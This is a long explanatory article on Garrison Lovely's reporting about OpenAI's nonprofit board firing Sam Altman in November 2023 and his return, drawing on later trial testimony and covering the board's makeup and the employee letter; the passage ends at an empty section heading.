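# Garrison Lovely's reporting on the November 2023 firing and return of Sam Altman

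## Garrison Lovely, OpenAI's nonprofit board and the five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the early hours of 22 November, Altman had the job back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board governed a charity that controlled a company investors were about to value at $86 billion, and the directors had committed to putting the interests of humanity ahead of those of investors and staff. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote an early account of these events in a January 2024 cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, and he has reported on OpenAI's nonprofit since.

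Lovely is a freelance journalist in Brooklyn who has written for The New York Times, Nature, Bloomberg, The Guardian and others. According to The Nation's author page, the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, named him in 2025 as an AI reporter to follow. Before AI became his main subject, he was best known for "Confessions of a McKinsey Whistleblower", a 2023 cover story in The Nation about the consulting firm. He writes the newsletter Obsolete, which covers the economics and geopolitics of AI, and wrote a book of the same name, which OR Books published with The Nation. According to the bookseller Porchlight's listing, the book came out on 29 September 2026, though it had earlier been announced for May.

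### The charity and the company under it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most economically valuable work better than people do, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form would let them raise the money and keep the mission. To do both, they created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the founders, announced it in *OpenAI LP* (2019) and called it a "capped-profit" company.

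OpenAI negotiated a cap in advance on what each investor and employee could earn, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the sum invested, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Brockman and Sutskever expected lower multiples in later rounds. Lovely pointed out in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* (2025), when OpenAI was abolishing the caps, that a cap that high makes no difference unless the company becomes enormously profitable.

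As a separate safeguard, the nonprofit board governed the for-profit arm from the first day and could dismiss its chief executive. By signing papers that opened with a large purple warning box, every investor and employee accepted that the company's obligation to its Charter (OpenAI's statement of principles) came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

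Lovely, like many others, describes the result as a fiduciary duty to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, and in an ordinary company the directors owe it to the company and its shareholders. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in 2019 that the for-profit arm's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the aims of the Charter. Humanity cannot go to court, so somebody has to enforce the duty on its behalf. In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* (2025), a newsletter post on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Lovely explained that the attorneys general of California and Delaware clearly have standing to do so, while a federal judge had found Musk's standing uncertain.

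In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI also said that it was committed to the mission but might revise its structure as the world changed. It eventually did so. Since October 2025, according to *Our structure*, the nonprofit has held ordinary stock in a public benefit corporation, with no cap on anyone's returns.

Much of the money came from Microsoft. It started with $1 billion, and Lovely put its cumulative investment since 2019 at $13 billion, for which it received 49 percent of the for-profit arm. The terms were unusual for an investment of that size. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, Microsoft's share of future profits was capped at 100 times its initial investment, or $100 billion on the first $1 billion, and the company received no seat on the nonprofit board. Microsoft therefore had no vote in November 2023 on whether Altman kept his job, even though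 it had billions of dollars at stake.

OpenAI's business had grown since Brockman and Sutskever described it. In 2019 OpenAI LP employed around 100 people and planned to develop new technology first and commercial products later. By late 2023 it had ChatGPT, and its employees were preparing to sell some of their equity to outside investors at the $86 billion valuation. Altman's dismissal disrupted that sale.

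### Six directors, evenly divided

In March 2019 the nonprofit board had eight members, three of them employees and five of them outsiders. By the autumn of 2023 it had six. Three of the outsiders had gone, among them the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who left in March 2023, and one new outsider, Helen Toner, had joined. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, an article from the technology newsletter, divides the six directors as follows:

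| Employees of OpenAI | Independent directors |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora |
| Greg Brockman, president and chairman of the board | Tasha McCauley, technology entrepreneur |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology |

Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each philanthropic dollar and sees the risks of advanced AI as one of its main concerns. In Platformer's view, the board had always mixed public-benefit and corporate interests, and by the time of the firing it had arguably tilted away from the corporate side.

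The change in numbers went the other way, though that view may be right about outlook. Outsiders outnumbered employees five to three in 2019, but four years later the two groups were equal. The three independent directors were one vote short of a majority, so they needed an insider to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever joined them. The two men who had announced the capped-profit structure together in 2019 were on opposite sides when the board dismissed Altman.

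### 17 to 22 November 2023

- Friday 17 November: The board announced that Altman was leaving both as chief executive and as a director. It appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was to keep his job at the company. He quit later that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*.
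- Monday 20 November: Around 3 a.m. Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman to run a new AI research unit, and Columbia Journalism Review lists Brockman as part of the same announcement. OpenAI employees circulated a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. John Salter (2023), in *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread*, a forum post of that day, put the number of people behind the threat at 500. The great majority of the staff eventually signed.
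- Wednesday 22 November: Shortly after 1 a.m. OpenAI announced that Altman was returning as chief executive. Two new directors joined the board: Bret Taylor, who had chaired the board of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The board gave its public reason on the first day, in *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023). It said a deliberative review had found that Altman was "not consistently candid" with the directors, which had made it harder for them to do their job, and that the board no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company. The directors gave no example. Most of the rest of the announcement covered Murati's qualifications and the mission, which the directors said they remained fully committed to serving.

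A sentence near the end that describes a majority of the board as independent is easy to misread. It was true of the four directors left after the dismissal, three of whom were outsiders, but not of the six who held office that morning.

People often misremember the wording of the board's reason. Columbia Journalism Review, for example, put "less than candid" in quotation marks. The board alleged a pattern of conduct by using the word "consistently", which would be a strange choice for a single lie. Its complaint was only about Altman's dealings with the directors. The announcement did not criticize any product or claim that Altman had neglected safety.

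*How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*, an article in The Nation by a different writer, quotes a second statement the board issued during the dispute. The directors blamed "Sam's behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board", which they said had undermined their ability to supervise the company as their mandate required. This statement was slightly more pointed than the first because it criticized Altman's behavior as well as his candor, but the directors again cited no incident.

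### What Lovely has written about it

Lovely's earliest known account of these events is a passage in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the cover story of Jacobin's winter issue, from January 2024. The passage takes up nine paragraphs, between 500 and 600 words, of a very long essay about whether advanced AI could end humanity and who profits from building it. Lovely places it after several pages on commercial pressure: Microsoft's investment, Google's hurry to release a rival chatbot, and the billions that the AI company Anthropic had taken from Google and Amazon. He ends the passage by endorsing a line from The Atlantic, "the money always wins".

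Lovely spent five months on the essay and interviewed or corresponded with three dozen people, according to *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a post on his newsletter. The firing must therefore have come late in the work. The interviewees he names in that post include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher David Chalmers, but nobody from OpenAI's board or management. For what happened inside the boardroom, he relied on other reporters, chiefly at The Wall Street Journal and The New Yorker, and on public posts by people who had worked with Altman. The passage is best treated as a synthesis of the press coverage as of December 2023, because Lovely had no independent source to correct that coverage where it was wrong or thin.

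Lovely returned to the subject in February 2024, in the newsletter post *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. He mainly argues that Altman was contradicting himself by trying to increase the supply of computing power, having argued in February 2023 that a larger supply would make the transition to AGI more dangerous. He discusses the firing only briefly. He notes that Toner and McCauley had reviewed drafts of the 2023 essay in which OpenAI set out its approach to AGI, and guesses that Altman's chip plans, which involved the Middle East, added to the tension with the board. He says he does not think any single discovery prompted the dismissal.

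In 2025 Lovely turned to OpenAI's restructuring, its effort to change the legal relationship between the nonprofit and the for-profit arm. His index page *Reporting on OpenAI's restructuring* lists seven newsletter posts, dated from 10 February to 28 October. This is original reporting, with documents he obtained and interviews with lawyers and former employees, and it is far more detailed than anything he wrote about November 2023. It relates to the firing mostly indirectly. The March post on the Musk lawsuit mentions the board's duty to humanity and discusses whether directors who breached their duties could be personally liable, but it does not recount the dismissal. The October post does not recount it either, but in a single parenthesis it cites OpenAI's "string of major scandals" under nonprofit control as evidence that corporate governance alone has limits.

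The book is about the attempt to build machines that can replace all human labor, and Lovely concludes that people should stop it. None of the eighteen chapter titles he published in an April 2026 newsletter post refers to OpenAI's board, but he names Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, among the people he spoke to for the book. His access to her by 2026 is relevant to his later work on the company.

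Lovely writes openly from the left. He headed that April post with a line from an early reader of the book, "Sam Altman Would Hate It." When the Jacobin story came out, he argued that the deeper divide over AI is between people trying to make the technology more profitable and people trying to make it more human. That argument fits well with a story in which a charity's directors dismiss a chief executive and then lose to Microsoft and a staff with shares to sell. Yet he did not adopt the explanation that would have suited it best, that directors alarmed about safety removed Altman for commercializing AI too fast. He reported that this explanation had spread in the first days, largely through online rumor and anonymous sources, and that later reporting pointed to a fundamental mistrust of Altman.

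## Why the board fired Altman

The safety explanation spread quickly because the directors offered almost no alternative. A day after the firing, Fortune (2023) described a leading theory that traced it to tension between OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its new commercial power, and linked that tension to a wider dispute in the AI industry between "accelerationists" and "doomers". In the popular version, the board's effective altruists removed Altman for selling OpenAI's models too aggressively at the expense of safety. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Jacobin quotes the founder of an online movement for building AI as fast as possible, who called effective altruists "basically terrorists" for destroying $80 billion of value overnight.

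Evidence against this version emerged almost at once. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that weekend that the board had not fired Altman over malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Lightcap was not a director and was passing on what managers had gathered, so the memo did little to settle the question. The Daily Beast's opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* quoted the part about malfeasance but still blamed doomerism.

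In January 2024, Lovely concluded from five pieces of evidence that the directors fired Altman because they mistrusted him, not because of "immediate concerns about AI safety".

### The evidence Lovely had in January 2024

The Wall Street Journal's reporting bears most directly on the directors' motives. It attributed the decision to "a consistent, slow erosion of trust over time" rather than to any single incident, which matches the board's complaint that Altman was not consistently candid.

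Lovely took two more items from a single December 2023 New Yorker article, so they do not corroborate each other. The magazine reported that some of the board's six members found Altman "manipulative and conniving". Altman and Brockman were two of the six, so "some" can hardly mean more than four people.

The other New Yorker item is the dispute over an academic paper that Helen Toner and her co-authors published in October 2023. The paper praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off elsewhere. Altman thought the paper criticized OpenAI's commitment to safety and tried to remove Toner from the board. Lovely writes that Altman "reportedly used dishonest tactics" but gives no detail. The Journal described the tactic in March 2025, reporting that Altman falsely told Sutskever that McCauley had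 said Toner should leave.

Altman had some reason to be annoyed. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn questioning in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever had supported removing Toner at one point, though he may have been influenced by what Altman told him about McCauley. The New Yorker also gave Altman's side, which Lovely left out. According to a person familiar with his thinking, Altman admitted that he had gone about removing a director clumsily, but denied trying to manipulate the board.

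Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind who had earlier worked at OpenAI, is the only named accuser on Lovely's list. Days after the firing, he wrote that Altman "lied to me on various occasions" and had been "deceptive, manipulative, and worse to others". His post shows that someone outside the board also complained about Altman's honesty, but Irving had no part in the board's decision, so the post is not evidence of why the directors voted as they did.

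The last item, that Altman had been fired before, is the weakest. Lovely states without qualification that Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, removed Altman as its head in 2019 over concerns that he put his own interests first. The claim goes back to a November 2023 Washington Post report. LittleSis' *Sam Altman and Paul Graham had a social relationship*, an entry in a database of connections among powerful people, quotes the report's central sentence, in which three unnamed people say that Graham flew from Britain to San Francisco to give Altman "the boot".

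Altman and Graham both deny that Altman was fired from Y Combinator. Graham said in May 2024 that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI. When Altman was about to become chief executive of OpenAI's for-profit arm, Graham's wife and co-founder, Jessica Livingston, told him to choose between the two jobs, and he agreed to give up Y Combinator. Graham added that they would have been happy for him to stay.

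An ultimatum of this kind may amount to a firing, as critics say, but Lovely used the episode as evidence of Altman's character, so the reason Altman left matters more than whether he was fired. Graham says the reason was that Altman's time was divided. The denial came four months after Lovely's article, so he could not have quoted it, but he did present what three anonymous people said as settled fact.

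### The Journal's list of examples

In an April 2025 newsletter post about OpenAI's restructuring, Lovely cited newer reporting by the Journal's Keach Hagey. Hagey had found that OpenAI executives collected dozens of examples of alleged lies and other toxic behavior by Altman, most of them backed by screenshots. Lovely repeated one example, in which Altman allegedly claimed, falsely, that the legal department had approved a release without safety testing.

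His paraphrase is somewhat stronger than the allegation. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through Hagey's article item by item. According to his summary, Altman told Mira Murati that the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model, from review by the company's safety board, an internal panel that vetted models before release, but the head lawyer denied saying so. A model can skip that review and still undergo testing. Mowshowitz, who believes Altman deserved to lose his job, did not think it was crazy to skip the panel in this case, but he objected to the lie about the lawyers.

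The main allegations in Mowshowitz's summary are these:

| What Altman allegedly said or left out | Whom he misinformed | Did it concern a safety review? |
|---|---|---|
| Said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when Toner found it had approved one | Directors | Yes |
| Did not mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval | Directors | Yes |
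| Said the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from the safety board | Murati | Yes |
| Said McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board | Sutskever | No |
| Did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release | Directors | No |
| Did not disclose that he personally owned OpenAI's investment fund, an arrangement he called temporary and tax-related | Directors | No |
| Promised the direction of research to both Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki | Both researchers | No |

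Mowshowitz worries a lot about AI risk and wrote partly to clear "the safety people" of blame for the firing, so he had a reason to favor this reading. The list still supports Lovely's main point, because most of the complaints on it are ones a board could make about a chief executive in any industry.

### What the witnesses said under oath

The people behind these reports testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman after the independent directors, probably through D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo to the three independent directors as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman. He feared that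 if Altman learned of the discussions about his removal, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible until enough directors had left that a majority of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he also said at the trial in May 2026 that he had discussed the idea with Murati "for a long time". This makes it less likely that sudden alarm over a new model led to the firing.

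The questioning also showed that Sutskever had checked little of the memo. Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati. In the memo, he repeated the claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer in question, about GPT-4 Turbo, and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. The memo listed several people whom the directors might want to interview, but he knew of no effort to follow up. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters, and that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

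Murati's own testimony, which the jury saw on video on 6 May 2026, partly addressed this weakness. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that lawyers asked her whether Altman had told her the truth about the legal department and the safety board, and she answered "no". According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026), an e-commerce news item, she also went to Kwon and confirmed that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". The allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, which Lovely had picked out a year earlier, now rests on sworn testimony from the person Altman was speaking to.

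Murati said that Altman undermined her and set executives against one another, but she is hard to dismiss as his enemy. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she also said that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She denied that safety was her complaint. A Business Insider report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, quotes her as saying that her concern was "about Sam creating chaos", because he told different people different things.

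The former directors gave broader reasons. In the same report, Toner lists Altman's pattern of behavior on honesty and candor, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes, and concerns that two of his managers had brought to the board. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and repeated crises caused by Altman's behavior, and said "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She had also heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, presents that allegation as central to the day's evidence.

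Toner had already said much of this in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, in some cases lied outright, and misinformed it about the company's few formal safety processes. Her accounts differ slightly on how the board learned of ChatGPT. On the podcast she said the board learned of it on Twitter, while in her deposition she said she first heard of it after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both can be true if different directors found out in different ways, and in both accounts Altman had not told them.

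There are fewer independent sources than witnesses, because Sutskever's evidence came largely from Murati and the directors relied on both of them. But Toner discovered the discrepancy over the GPT-4 approvals herself, and McCauley learned of the India test from an employee who took her aside after a board meeting. Murati and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI, which gives them a motive to damage Altman. Sutskever's motive is weaker than it looks, because when he testified he still held a stake in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his lawyers.

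### Altman's defense and the law firm's review

Altman rejects the accusation. In court, Musk's lawyer named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. He also denied fostering a toxic culture of lying and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI argues that Musk sued mainly to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That may be true, but the directors' complaints date from 2023, before Musk filed the suit.

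Altman's best formal defense is a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The board commissioned it after his return, under its two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary and announced that Altman was rejoining the board. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, so this finding clears him of less than it seems to. The firm agreed with Lovely that the firing was caused by a breakdown in the relationship and trust between Altman and the board, and not by concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

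The agreement would be more convincing if outsiders could read the findings. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz examined the review in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which Mowshowitz (thezvi) discusses in *OpenAI #16*. They reported that the review concentrated on possible criminality and that the firm gave its results orally rather than in a written report. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Sutskever, whom the reviewers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but was too far removed to judge the investigation.

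Farrow and Marantz also studied Sutskever's memos, together with notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. They found no single decisive piece of evidence. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Many of the incidents would look trivial alone, such as offering the same job to two people and telling contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream. A sympathetic reader could see Altman as a conflict-averse manager who told people what they wanted to hear, and Murati's testimony partly supports that reading. But it is harder to apply to the claims about the safety board, which were checkable statements of fact.

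### Whether trust and safety can be separated

Those claims also make "trust, not safety" an awkward summary. Three of the seven allegations in the table concern safety reviews, as does the example Lovely chose in 2025. OpenAI's directors had little way to know whether the company was following its safety procedures except by asking management. If the chief executive's answers were unreliable, the board could not oversee safety, even if every model OpenAI released was harmless.

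David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made this argument at the trial. Lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. According to The Mendocino Voice, he said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and Sutskever could not confirm one of the facts Schizer was asked to assume. Schizer's reasoning does not depend on that fact, because the false statement would have misled the people responsible for oversight whether or not the review took place.

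Some of those who voted to fire Altman also seem to have thought that his honesty mattered more because of what the company was trying to build. Sutskever wrote that Altman's behavior "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI", in a passage that Farrow and Marantz quote. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

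The evidence that the firing was a doomer coup remains thin, and the most suggestive piece concerns events after the vote. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the directors spent part of that weekend discussing a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever opposed it, and recalled that the other directors were much more open to it, especially Toner. He did not know which side had proposed it, and the talks ended very quickly. The episode suggests that some directors would have been comfortable with a more safety-minded company in charge, but it does not show that they removed Altman for that reason. No witness has named a product or planned release that the board fired him to stop.

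Lovely's original wording is easier to defend than the slogan because he ruled out only "immediate" concerns about safety. The directors could have had no such concerns and still concluded that they needed a chief executive whose statements about safety they could believe.

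## How Altman returned and who replaced the board

The directors had the legal right to act on that conclusion. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director in writing, without a meeting or a warning. Nobody outside the board could dismiss the directors, so Altman needed their agreement to return, and anyone who wanted them gone had to persuade them to resign.

Lovely covers Altman's return in two paragraphs of the Jacobin essay. He concludes that OpenAI's executives and Altman worked with Microsoft and the staff "to engineer his successful return". He wrote this before any of the private messages were public. Many of them came out at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which the jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Those messages largely support Lovely's conclusion.

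### How the directors lost control

Lovely starts with the fact that the board said almost nothing about why it fired Altman. The directors told OpenAI's managers little more. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes at one meeting to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would quit if they did neither.

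Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had no warning of the firing and that he, too, could not get clear answers from directors about their specific reasons. He thought one of them should have called Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, beforehand. "Amateur city, as far as I was concerned," he said of OpenAI that weekend, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

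The directors' case rested heavily on Murati, and she did not defend it. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. Murati had wanted the board to legitimize the firing before she would serve. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Toner thought Murati "didn't realize that she was the wind" and was the person best placed to legitimize the firing herself.

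Murati was by then helping Altman. The two exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, starting on the Sunday evening. She told him that the directors had explained their reasons to her, would not change their minds, and wanted a new chief executive in place that night. Their choice was Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. She hoped that Nadella could "help undo this". Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati thought it would make no difference, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want Altman's "hand on agi". The exchange shows that Altman knew about the letter and was discussing when to use it, though it does not prove that he organized it.

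In the early hours of Monday, Microsoft announced a new research lab under Altman, which Lovely notes came with positions for every OpenAI employee. This made the letter's threat of mass resignation more credible, because employees no longer had to find new jobs first and could keep working for Altman. Lovely adds that Microsoft would have preferred Altman back at OpenAI. Nadella testified that he made the offer anyway to reassure customers and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said.

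About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97 percent, signed the letter threatening to take Microsoft's offer. Field puts the total at more than 750. Murati signed first. Early on Monday she texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign" and told him that Sutskever had signed too.

The board still had its legal power after Sutskever changed sides, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were three of the four remaining directors. But if the staff left, those three would control a company with almost no employees, while Microsoft would still have its stake in the technology. "It all just doesn't disappear," Nadella told the court.

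The deal that followed was a compromise. Altman had repeatedly insisted that every director who voted against him resign, according to Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation, but D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at that point, and Altman accepted an internal investigation, which became the WilmerHale review.

### What happened to Microsoft's shares

Lovely writes that the firing "initially" sent Microsoft's stock down 5 percent, or $140 billion, citing a post on a site called The Business Anecdote. But the stock closed only 1.7 percent lower, falling from $376.17 on Thursday 16 November to $369.85 on Friday. With about 7.4 billion shares outstanding, that is a loss of roughly $47 billion, a third of Lovely's figure.

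The news broke about half an hour before trading ended on Friday, which left investors little time to react that day, but on Monday the stock rose to a record close of $377.44, after Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman. Lovely's figure for the fall is therefore wrong, unless it describes a brief low outside normal trading hours. He is right that the stock hit an all-time high when Altman was reinstated, but Wednesday's close of $377.85 was only 41 cents above Monday's. Investors seem to have been content with either outcome, as long as Microsoft could profit from Altman's work.

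### Why the staff signed

In a parenthesis, Lovely writes that Altman appears to be popular but notes that the firing disrupted the employee share sale. He put it more strongly in his April 2025 newsletter post, writing that the employees' ability to sell billions in equity "hung in the balance".

The sale was at risk. Fortune (2023) reported on 20 November that Thrive Capital, an investment firm, and possibly others had offered to buy the shares, that the offer was due to close in early December, and that no money had yet been wired. It called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned to OpenAI. The staff stood to receive far less than $86 billion, the valuation of the whole company. After Altman came back, Thrive went ahead with the purchase.

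Fortune pointed out that a mass move to Microsoft would also have prevented the sale. Employees could therefore save their payout only if the board gave in before they carried out their threat. This fits the idea that the letter was a bargaining move by people with shares to sell. It also means that anyone who sincerely intended to leave was prepared to give up the sale. The timing of the sale shows what employees had to lose, but not how many signed for that reason.

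Loyalty to Altman was the most visible motive. Hundreds of employees posted heart symbols online to support his return, and many posted the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people". These posts are weak evidence of what employees privately thought, particularly since Altman might soon have been their boss again. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup". If those reports were accurate, some of the loyalty was a response to Altman's own account of events, which the directors did little to counter.

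Of the possible reasons for signing the letter, fear that OpenAI would collapse has the best support from the signers themselves. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reports. He has an obvious interest in giving a respectable reason for abandoning his own decision within three days. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave the same reason with less at stake. She told the jury that she thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating and its employees from ending up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness against OpenAI, so she had little reason to flatter Altman. Her testimony shows that someone could sign the letter out of concern for the mission the board believed it was protecting.

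In the letter, the signatories mostly expressed anger at how the board had acted. They wrote that "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" had jeopardized their work and undermined the mission and the company. They also objected that the board had replaced Murati as interim chief executive within two days. The letter is the only evidence of motive from the time that covers nearly all the staff, though people often sign a text without sharing every complaint in it. Most of the signatories cannot have known that Murati, whose name came first on the letter, could have explained much of the board's decision to them.

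Some employees probably signed because it was risky not to. Only about 25 names were missing, so each was easy to notice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign and later described pressure to do so. He agreed that the directors should resign, but objected that the letter did not ask for independent replacements. Toner also said in 2024 that employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, notes that a large share of those who did not sign had left six months later, and infers that many signatories were protecting themselves. The departures are weaker evidence than he suggests, because people unhappy with OpenAI's direction had other reasons to leave.

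Employees signed for all of these reasons, so the 97 percent figure cannot show which mattered most. Lovely originally said only that the share sale was worth noting, and the evidence supports little more than that. Money probably made the revolt larger and firmer, but Campbell's and Sutskever's testimony more directly supports fear of collapse as a motive.

### The new directors

Bloomberg News reported during the crisis that investors had drawn up a list of possible replacement directors, said to include Bret Taylor. Taylor became chairman. At the trial, the jury saw text messages in which Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed new board members with Altman, whom those directors would supervise.

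The board changed repeatedly after that:

- **November 2023:** Microsoft, "loath to be 'blindsided' again" in Lovely's words, took a nonvoting seat beside Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, which let it attend meetings without a say in decisions.
- **March 2024:** Three new directors joined when Altman regained his seat: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart.
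- **July 2024:** Microsoft gave up its nonvoting seat while competition regulators were examining its ties to OpenAI.
- **November 2025:** Summers resigned after the release of emails between him and the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.
- **May 2026:** The nonprofit board had eight members, including Altman. According to Courthouse News, all of them except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the board of the for-profit company.

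Campbell worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. In the April 2025 post, Lovely reported that at least seven of the ten "independent" directors listed on OpenAI's website, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that already did business with OpenAI. He based this on filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, news reports, and data from Crunchbase, which tracks private companies and their investors.

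The only example Lovely names is Taylor, who founded Sierra, an AI start-up and OpenAI customer then valued at $4.5 billion. Taylor had publicly promised to take no part in decisions where he had a conflict of interest. The total is hard to check because the text of the post doesn't name the other six directors or say how large an investment had to be to count as significant. Lovely does not claim that any director voted to favor a private investment.

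OpenAI could call these directors independent because of how it defined the word. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told Lovely that OpenAI's 2019 test was whether a director held equity in OpenAI. She said the law also considers financial interests in an organization's partners, such as suppliers and customers. A director who owns part of a customer may gain from cheaper access to OpenAI's models without owning shares in OpenAI. The list of ten also included Altman, who, as chief executive, is not independent of management in any ordinary sense.

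Recusal works well enough when one director has a conflict over one contract, but it is less useful when most of the board has similar interests. If all seven directors with such interests recused themselves from a decision affecting OpenAI's customers in general, only three would be left to make it.

### A later case of staff pressure

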